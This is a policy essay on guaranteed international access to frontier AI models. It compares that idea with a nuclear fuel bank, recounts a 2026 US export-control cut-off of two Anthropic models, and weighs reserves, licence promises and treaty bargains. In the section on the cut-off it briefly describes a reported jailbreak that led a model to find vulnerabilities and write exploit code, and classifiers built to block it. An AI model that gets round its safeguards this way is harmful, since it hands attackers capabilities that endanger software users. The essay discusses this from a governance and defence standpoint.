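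The proposed body would copy the IAEA's inspections but not its fuel bank, so chips and weights would not pass into international custody. The statement also calls for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This would help a government judge a model but would not guarantee that the government could use one.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement when it came out. By November, 32 states supported it, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. France had gathered support for a separate Paris Call for AI Security, and President Macron wanted companies to accept its principles before they could sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That requirement would bind sellers without guaranteeing supply to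 buyers.

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, with no negotiated outcome planned. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which his envoy had said beforehand would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists comparable assessments, shared lessons from incidents and help for countries to test AI locally as parts of the framework. Guterres had also proposed a fund to build countries' AI capacity. This is closer to supply than anything in the September statement, but it would not oblige any developer or government to keep a service running.

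In a brief published the day before the summit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the UN, said countries can also get access to AI by using existing systems, adapting open models or building their own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that open models, rented compute and local data can produce useful language models at modest cost. A country that followed this advice would still depend on the companies or governments renting it chips, and on developers continuing to publish new models.

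## The June 2026 cut-off of two Anthropic models

A country that uses AI on a foreign company's servers can lose access in an afternoon. In June 2026 the US government restricted two models made by Anthropic, and users worldwide, including Americans, lost access to them for almost three weeks. This was probably the closest AI has come to the kind of interruption that fuel banks exist to cover.

### From release to restoration

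Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. From then on it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including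 Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given about 200 organisations a version called Mythos Preview, and that a few of them, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access after the cut-off. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not keep access.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All the listed organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The licence requirement still applied to Fable 5, and Lutnick kept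 the right to change the list "at any time".

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign partners because Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got it only in September, about ten weeks after the controls ended. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

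### The security reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The concern began with a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. If a jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5, anyone with an account had a very capable hacking tool.

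Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same task. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, almost no developer could release a new model.

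Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders cannot assess that claim without the evaluation, and Anthropic says the letter included no details of the concern.

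The technical fix was fairly small. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

### An export order that stopped American customers

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require licences when exports might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

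The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered the whole world, Britain as much as China. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that. The letter also applied inside the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export". A French engineer at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco therefore needed a licence.

American citizens did not need one, and lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. Checking who had logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies build models into their own software, which may automatically pass on requests from foreign employees.

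Commerce may not have had the power to do this. It had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the required consultation with other agencies and the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that orders of this kind did not need one.

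After the June cut-off, Anthropic restored access to its models by negotiating, not by any of these means. According to Spencer Fane, the company committed to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, and its letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

### What allied governments tried

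The EU already knew it needed Washington's consent. Digi24's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială* reports that the US government at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments and approved access for the EU only in early June, after weeks of talks. Accounts differ on whether ENISA had started using the model when the order came.

On 14 June a European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (PYMNTS,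 2026) reports that she later raised the ban with the Trump administration and spoke to Anthropic.

Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely be global. An official said exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", in a news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that French leaders called for faster support for the French AI developer Mistral.

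No ally appears to have won an exemption. Fable 5 came back for everyone at once, after Anthropic changed its safeguards. The G7 discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, but a state's access would still depend on the United States continuing to trust it.

### Would a fuel bank have covered it?

A state can draw on the uranium bank only if it cannot get fuel elsewhere. Only Anthropic could supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so in that sense the market could not replace them. But a hospital that used Fable 5 to summarise patients' notes could have switched to Opus 4.8 or to another company's model. An AI bank would therefore have to decide whether a state qualifies when it loses a particular model, or only when it can no longer do the work it used the model for.

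ENISA would have had a better claim than the hospital, because it wanted abilities that few models had. Its claim could still have been disputed, since the EU had been able to use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber since May.

The bank would also have to decide whether the cut-off was political. The United States called it a security measure, and White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and get Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). But earlier in the year the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A foreign government could reasonably suspect that the order partly continued that dispute.

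The supplier's reason for a cut-off matters less with uranium, because a fault in one company's shipment does not affect the cylinders stored in Oskemen. A stored copy of Fable 5, however, would have had the same weakness as the original, so the bank could not have released it responsibly without first judging whether the American concern was justified.

An AI bank would also have to act faster than a fuel bank. A reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gives the IAEA's Director General time to examine a request. Anthropic's customers had no warning, and the episode was over in less time than one uranium consignment took to reach Kazakhstan. An AI bank that waited for an application might have delivered nothing until July. To help in time, it would have needed to approve the hospital and the ministry in advance and switch them to the reserve within hours.

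### What a reserve would have needed

The June 2026 cut-off was mild for most users, so a reserve should be judged against a more severe one. For example, the US government could block foreign access to every American model for six months while a European hospital and a ministry depended on one of them. To keep both running, a reserve would need a fairly current copy of the model, chips and staff to run it, and the legal right to do so.

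Fable 5 was cut off three days after its release. A bank could have held a copy only if Anthropic had deposited the weights on release day, and that deposit would have been an export that the US government could have refused to license. An older model would have been good enough for the hospital. The bank would also have needed the classifiers that screen requests, because much of Fable 5's protection is not in the weights.

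The chips would have to be outside both the United States and the control of American companies. Customers also used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but renting from their European data centres would not have helped, because the US government can give those companies orders too. A EuroHPC machine such as JUPITER would be safer, and the EU already has the right to claim time on it in a crisis. But the reserve could serve only users such as hospitals and ministries, because Anthropic's models have hundreds of millions of users and The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* lists large data centres and power generation among the things Europe lacks.

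A frontier model needs engineers who know how to spread it over many chips and keep it running. Most people with experience of a particular closed model work for its developer, and the US government could presumably forbid them to help. The bank would therefore need its own engineers, who would have to practise by running the deposited model regularly.

The legal right is the hardest part. Lutnick's letter required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A bank in Germany would be re-exporting the weights if it sent them to a ministry in France, and transferring them in-country if it gave them to a hospital in Munich. The letter was addressed only to Anthropic, so Commerce might have had to send the bank a separate letter, but it could do that in a day.

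A bank that kept the weights and let the hospital use them over a network might be able to rely on the doubts about Commerce's authority over remote access. A bank that handed over the weights could not, because it would be transferring the technology itself.

| What the reserve needs | What the United States could still do |
|---|---|
| A current copy of the model | Refuse to license the deposit, or stop later updates |
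| Chips outside US control | Withhold new chips, spare parts and software support, but probably not stop chips already running |
| Trained staff | Forbid the developer's engineers to help |
| A legal right to run the model | Require a licence for re-export or local transfer, unless it had given that right up in advance |

The United States would have found it hard to stop a determined host from running a copy that was already abroad. But a host that ignored an American order could expect to receive no more models and perhaps no more chips, and few governments would risk that to end an 18-day interruption.

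### Comparing the remedies

Storing model weights abroad in advance gives the strongest protection if the United States agrees beforehand not to block their use, but it is also the remedy Washington has most reason to refuse. If officials feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence might exploit a model over a network, they would be unlikely to want its weights stored abroad, because a single theft could not be undone.

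A second supplier is much cheaper, and it was the remedy that worked in June, because customers could move to another model the same day. However, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. A hospital that replaces one American supplier with another is therefore protected against a dispute with a company but still exposed to a decision by the US government.

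An open-weight model on European chips does not have that weakness, and the best open models are only months behind closed ones. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that restrictions like these will push more countries towards open models. The hospital would have to prepare in advance, though. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check data rules, customer commitments and their own testing procedures before they switch, and a hospital that left these checks until an emergency would lose days or weeks.

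The last remedy is a promise to grant export licences, like the UK's Nuclear Fuel Assurance. The United States would agree in advance that certain foreign hospitals and ministries could keep using a model even if Washington restricted everyone else. The list attached to the letter of 26 June shows this can work. Commerce named organisations, covered their foreign employees, and left Anthropic to restore only those accounts, so nobody needed to check each user's nationality or move any weights.

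But Lutnick could remove a name from that list at any time, whereas the British promise is binding. The officials who refused Britain an exemption in June seem unlikely to sign a binding version. ENISA's ten-week wait also suggests that a licence alone is not enough, because the developer must still agree to supply.

RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would fight a suspension order in court. That might deter a government from issuing a poorly justified order, but a lawsuit takes months, and the service could be off in the meantime.

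For an ordinary public service, an open-weight model tested in advance looks like the best of these options, since using it requires nobody's permission. An agency that wanted the best available tool for finding software flaws would have needed the licence promise instead.

### Keeping an emergency brake

The US government's best argument against assured access is that any guarantee strong enough to keep Fable 5 running in June would also have kept it running if the danger had been serious. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. When that happens to a model on the developer's own servers, the company can switch it off or install a better classifier for every user. If ten countries hold copies, all ten operators have to act, and attackers can keep using the jailbreak on any copy whose operator is slow or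 unwilling to do so.

Copies abroad would also be harder to monitor. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks. It could not do this on servers run by an international bank, and a ministry might object if the bank kept the data instead.

Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. So they disagree more about who may block a release, and on what evidence, than about whether releases should ever be blocked.

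The June cut-off is weak evidence that a government needs the power to suspend a model immediately, since older models could do the same things as the two that were cut off. But Anthropic and the government took two weeks to review the evidence together, which would be too long to wait before acting on a more dangerous flaw. A supply agreement could therefore let the supplier's government suspend a model immediately for perhaps a week, and require that government to convince an independent technical panel before extending the suspension.

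The panel would need written criteria, and could start with the scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on at least the first two, and the suspension would probably have lapsed within days. The panel's obvious weakness is that a government may refuse to show secret evidence to a group that includes foreigners.

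The agreement could also guarantee a service rather than a particular model. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. During a suspension, a bank could likewise send all of a hospital's requests to an older model that lacks the dangerous ability, and the hospital would lose very little. The loss would be much greater for ENISA, which needs for defence the same ability that the United States would be trying to withhold. Supplier governments are very unlikely to give up the right to suspend access to that ability.

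## Would guaranteed access stop states building their own frontier AI?

ElBaradei hoped that states with an assured supply of reactor fuel would not build enrichment plants. Several researchers have proposed similar bargains for AI, in which a state accepts rules and receives chips, models or money in return. Most of these bargains would not require the state to stop training frontier models.

### Three bargains

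Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards face restrictions on the nuclear exports they can receive. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that tracked their chips and met the standards of an International AI Agency. A state that broke the rules would lose its supply, but could regain it by complying again.

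The members would start with a registry of chips, which would need reports from as few as six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors would then check at random for smuggling. Future chips might confirm their own location or stop working without regular approval. Only a few exporters would need to join the agreement, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain.

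Belfield considers it an advantage that chips go out of date within years or even months, because no state could stockpile enough of them to ignore the agreement. Exporters would therefore keep their leverage. The uranium bank, by contrast, reassures its customers because its stock lasts, whatever suppliers do later.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a broader bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting either commitment. The states that gained most from AI would have to contribute. Poorer members could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them, reserved capacity to run them, support for building their own expertise, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and thereby losing access to frontier chips and software.

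MacAskill's terms are the strictest. Under the Forethought plan, a country outside the project is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not attacked a member. Such a country can trade in AI products, buy API access to the models the project has chosen to open up, and receive part of the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing. The members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.

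That equity is worth less than it sounds. The project would split half of it equally between countries and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, a country with 1% of the world's people would get about 0.076% of the project. If the project paid out $100 billion in profits in a year, that country would receive about $76 million, a little under a dollar per person. The API access and trade would probably matter much more. But only full members could buy frontier chips, so other countries would depend on the project's servers for its models.

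| Bargain | What a state gives up | What it receives | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Freedom to train frontier models without inspection | Advanced chips | The exporting members, if the state does not comply |
| Chips for Peace | Freedom to set its own frontier safety rules and to supply non-members | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | The other members, by expelling it |
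| Good standing | Training above 10^27 FLOP without permission | API access, trade, equity and a promise about sovereignty | Members with two-thirds of the votes |

The United States would have 52% of the equity in MacAskill's project, so it could block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. If countries needed such a vote to gain good standing, the United States could keep any of them out, but if they had good standing until such a vote removed it, the United States could protect its friends. The draft treaty doesn't say which rule would apply.

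Only MacAskill's bargain requires a state to refrain from frontier training. Under the other two, a state that followed the rules could train any model it liked, and under Belfield's agreement it could also buy the chips to do so. Those two bargains might make national programmes safer, but would not necessarily reduce their number.

Trade restrictions could put more pressure on states to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposed organisation that would certify states' compliance with safety standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, most other countries would find it expensive to stay out.

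### When building is worth it

A simple rule shows what a guarantee can and cannot change. A state builds its own frontier programme if:

*value of its own programme − cost > value of access × (1 − risk of losing access)*

The value of the programme includes everything the government wants from it, such as public services, military uses, independence and prestige. The rule assumes that a state which builds loses the access on offer, as it would under MacAskill's terms if it trained without permission. All the numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units:

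| | Small state | Middle power | Leading power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of its own programme | 20 | 60 | 300 |
| Cost | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| **Net value of building** | **−10** | **30** | **200** |
| Value of access with no risk of loss | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Value of access at 30% risk | 7 | 28 | 70 |
| Value of access at 5% risk | 9.5 | 38 | 95 |
| Decision without a guarantee (30% risk) | Relies on access | Builds | Builds |
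| Decision with a guarantee (5% risk) | Relies on access | Relies on access | Builds |

The guarantee reduces only the risk in the last term, and here it changes only the decision of the middle power, which stops building once that risk falls below 25%. The leading power would build even if it could never lose access. The small state would not have built anyway, so the guarantee just makes its services more secure.

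A guarantee is worth at most the original risk of losing access multiplied by the value of access. For the middle power, this is 30% of 40, or 12. If a hostile neighbour made the military side of the middle power's programme worth 15 more, the net value of building would rise to 45. No guarantee would then be enough, because even risk-free access is worth only 40.

An offer of guaranteed access works best before a state has spent much on its own programme. Suppose the middle power has already paid 20 of the 30 for data centres. Finishing the programme costs another 10 and brings in 60, for a net value of 50. Access is worth at most 40, so the state finishes the programme.

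The result also depends on whether a state that builds its own frontier AI keeps its guaranteed access. The uranium bank lets a state buy fuel while it builds an enrichment plant. Suppose an AI guarantee had similar terms, and that 25 of the middle power's benefit of 60 came from civilian services that foreign models could provide equally well. The other 35, from military use, independence and prestige, would still exceed the cost of 30, so the state would build even if its access were perfectly secure. A guarantee would be more likely to stop it if building meant losing access, but governments would resist that condition, as many did when NTI first proposed the uranium bank.

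The rule leaves out two complications. One is that the value of independence depends partly on the risk of losing access. Guaranteed access would make a government want its own model less if it wanted one only as protection against a cut-off, but not if it wanted to decide what values a model teaches schoolchildren.

An average risk can also understate the danger. The June cut-off was short, and most users could switch to another model. A government is more likely to lose access for longer during a serious dispute with its supplier, which may be when it needs AI most. It might reasonably build its own programme even if such a dispute was unlikely.

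### Whether states would believe the promise

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) argues that sharing AI's benefits could make states less likely to race, because losing would do them less harm. A state might gain more by cutting its own AI spending and accepting a share than by entering a race it would probably lose, but it will do so only if it believes the share will arrive.

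Governments have good reason to doubt a guarantee of access. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 donors exceeded that target in 2023. Rules on AI exports can also change quickly. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described a US rule that divided the world into three groups for access to advanced chips. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia had no access, and most other countries were in between. The Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. A government that had planned around its place in the middle group would have had to make new plans.

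A supplier could also use access to pressure its customers. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could supply a country generously for years, then threaten to stop once the country's public services depended on its models. The country might then be worse off than if it had never accepted access.

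Enforcing the bargains conflicts with making access secure. O'Keefe warns that a state must not be able to leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it received, since it could then use them without following the rules. But if the supplier can take everything back, the state still has a reason to build its own frontier AI.

Suppliers could reduce this conflict by agreeing to withdraw access only after an independent body finds that the state has broken a written rule. A state that kept the rules would then face a much lower risk of losing access, and suppliers could still punish one that did not. O'Keefe suggests that allies may want procedures to restrain the more powerful members of an export-control group. But the United States would have to agree not to act alone, and in June it refused to exempt even Britain from its order.

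### A joint programme for middle powers

Some researchers think middle powers should stop relying on such promises. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by an AI governance group at Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. They argue that other countries must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". If a country relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can restrict the service or copy sensitive data, but a country that limits its use of them may fall behind economically and militarily.

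The blueprint proposes that these countries develop frontier models together. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to nearly $21 billion. Few middle powers could afford that alone. But a training run costs the same however many people later use the model, so each partner's share falls as more countries join. Joint ownership of the model would guarantee their access.

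A joint programme would compete strongly with an outside guarantee. Suppose five middle powers shared a programme that cost 50 of the invented units, or 10 each. If each state valued it at 50 instead of 60 because it had to share control, the net value to each would be 40, the same as foreign access with no risk. The joint programme would also add one frontier developer instead of five.

The blueprint's case for feasibility is weaker. According to the Epoch AI data it uses, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s in October 2025, while the other six G7 countries together had about 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up some of the difference with new methods and new data centres. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who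 left those countries to work for American companies, many of whom may not want to return.

The partners would also still need American chips, as the blueprint concedes in a footnote. They would swap dependence on foreign models for dependence on foreign hardware. That is probably an improvement, because chips already delivered would keep working after a cut-off and an API would not, but the partners would have to keep buying new chips to stay near the frontier.

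### The UN panel's cheaper route

In a November 2026 brief, the UN scientific panel disputes that countries need frontier models to build AI capacity. As quoted by Xinhua, the panel considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models still uncertain, and thinks countries can get "sovereign AI" from adapted open models or smaller systems for particular tasks.

The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, adds that task-specific systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. It also says that access is not enough, because models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. A guaranteed supply of the same model would not solve either problem. The panel thinks investment in data would have the most lasting value, since a country can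 reuse the data with later models, but governments and companies currently invest least in it.

The panel and the blueprint disagree partly because they address different aims. A health ministry that wants to read X-rays in rural clinics can follow the panel's advice, but a defence ministry that fears a rival's cyber-attacks may not be satisfied with a model several months behind the best. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to stop the release of open models as they become more dangerous. This had not yet happened everywhere by August 2026, when GLM-5.3 was published, though China could still restrict later models.

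An open model can also serve as a fallback, which reduces the need for a guarantee. Suppose the middle power in the table could switch to an open model worth 30 whenever it lost foreign access. At a 30% risk of losing access, the combination would be worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 37. Subtracting a cost of 2 for keeping chips and staff ready would leave 35, still more than the 30 it would get from building. In this example, the fallback does almost as well as a guarantee and needs no promise from the supplier, but it depends on developers continuing to publish good models.

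### What the EU, the Gulf states and Barbados want

"Sovereign AI" can mean running and adapting a model domestically or training a frontier model from scratch. Guaranteed access could substitute for training, but it is less useful to a government that mainly wants a model on its own servers, unless the guarantee includes the weights.

The EU wants to do both in its planned gigafactories. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. A gigafactory of that size could reach MacAskill's threshold of 10^27 FLOP in roughly four to six months, if its chips performed like H100s or JUPITER's. The EU would therefore need permission for the kind of training the gigafactories are meant to make possible.

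The June cut-off cannot have prompted these plans, because the legal basis for gigafactories was already in force in January 2026. After the cut-off, the Commission pressed Washington over access and French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, but public budgets usually take longer than a few months to change.

The EU's behaviour suggests that it wants both access and its own capacity. A guarantee could still affect the gigafactories, because private investors are expected to provide most of the money. If European companies could count on American models, investors might expect fewer customers for European ones. A project could then fail even if no government had decided to trust the guarantee.

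The Gulf states have a different bargain with the United States. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to continue developing secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in compute. It also recommended giving other countries useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". This is close to ElBaradei's argument, although CNAS also wants the United States to be the preferred supplier.

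These partnerships give the Gulf states data centres and experience in running them. The machines in these data centres can often train models too. Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that companies in the UAE, France and Canada were pursuing frontier AI. Belfield expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent any agreement that limits their chip imports. This evidence is from before June 2026, so it cannot show whether the cut-off changed their plans.

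The UAE has ruled out uranium enrichment, which would have brought it little commercial benefit and much suspicion. A frontier AI company, by contrast, can attract customers and investors, and no treaty or strong international norm discourages a country from having one. A government's willingness to rely on others for nuclear fuel is therefore weak evidence that it would rely on them for AI.

Smaller countries that invoke sovereignty may want something more modest than their own frontier AI. At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for local AI development to protect national sovereignty, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. She asked for investment in infrastructure, diverse data and training for workers. Barbados could do much of this with existing models, so her call does not suggest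 that it would build frontier AI if it lacked guaranteed access.

### How access could encourage building

The best argument for guaranteed access is that it would come as competing grows more expensive. If the blueprint's projections are right, many governments will soon be unable to afford a frontier programme, and a reliable supply would give their leaders an acceptable reason to stop trying. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a legitimate international channel for powerful AI could ease competition between states. A guarantee might also discourage governments from starting expensive programmes that would never reach the frontier.

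But access can also prepare a country to build its own frontier AI. Companies that use a foreign model every day create a market for a domestic one. Engineers who adapt and run it learn some of the skills they would need to train their own. API access mostly creates demand, while weights and chips also give engineers practice, so these more secure forms of access would do the most to help a national programme.

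Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology can encourage a state to join the race. A state that is far behind may not compete, but if the leader's help narrows the gap, its better chance of winning may persuade it to enter. Giving a state money or a finished service should carry less of this risk than giving it chips, data or training methods, but governments that want independence are likely to ask for chips and expertise. Support of this kind is already growing. WAM reports that the UN-backed network for building AI capacity has 27 centres in five regions. These centres could help countries test and adapt models, and a few of their staff might later join frontier projects.

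Bargaining gives states another reason to start building. MacAskill lists the threat of a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", as one way allies could persuade the United States to share control. Only a country with chips and researchers can make that threat. If suppliers give the best terms to states that could plausibly build their own AI, other states have a reason to develop that ability before they negotiate.

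None of these bargains gives the leaders much reason to stop. The United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI compute between them, by the blueprint's estimate, and neither would want to depend on the other for frontier models. The United States could offer China API access, but China would still fear what the American military might do with a better model.

A promise about security would address that fear more directly. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained a very dominant position, it might share some benefits with rivals to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically difficult. MacAskill's proposed promise to respect other countries' sovereignty has a similar purpose, but rivals would have to trust it when they were least able to respond if the United States broke it.

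Guaranteed access could still help a leading project slow down by keeping middle powers out of the race. MacAskill wants his proposed project to have at least a short-term monopoly so that it can pause for a few months at dangerous points without losing its lead. But if China kept training, the project would have much less time to pause, and only an agreement that limited both sides and let each verify the other's compliance would give it more.
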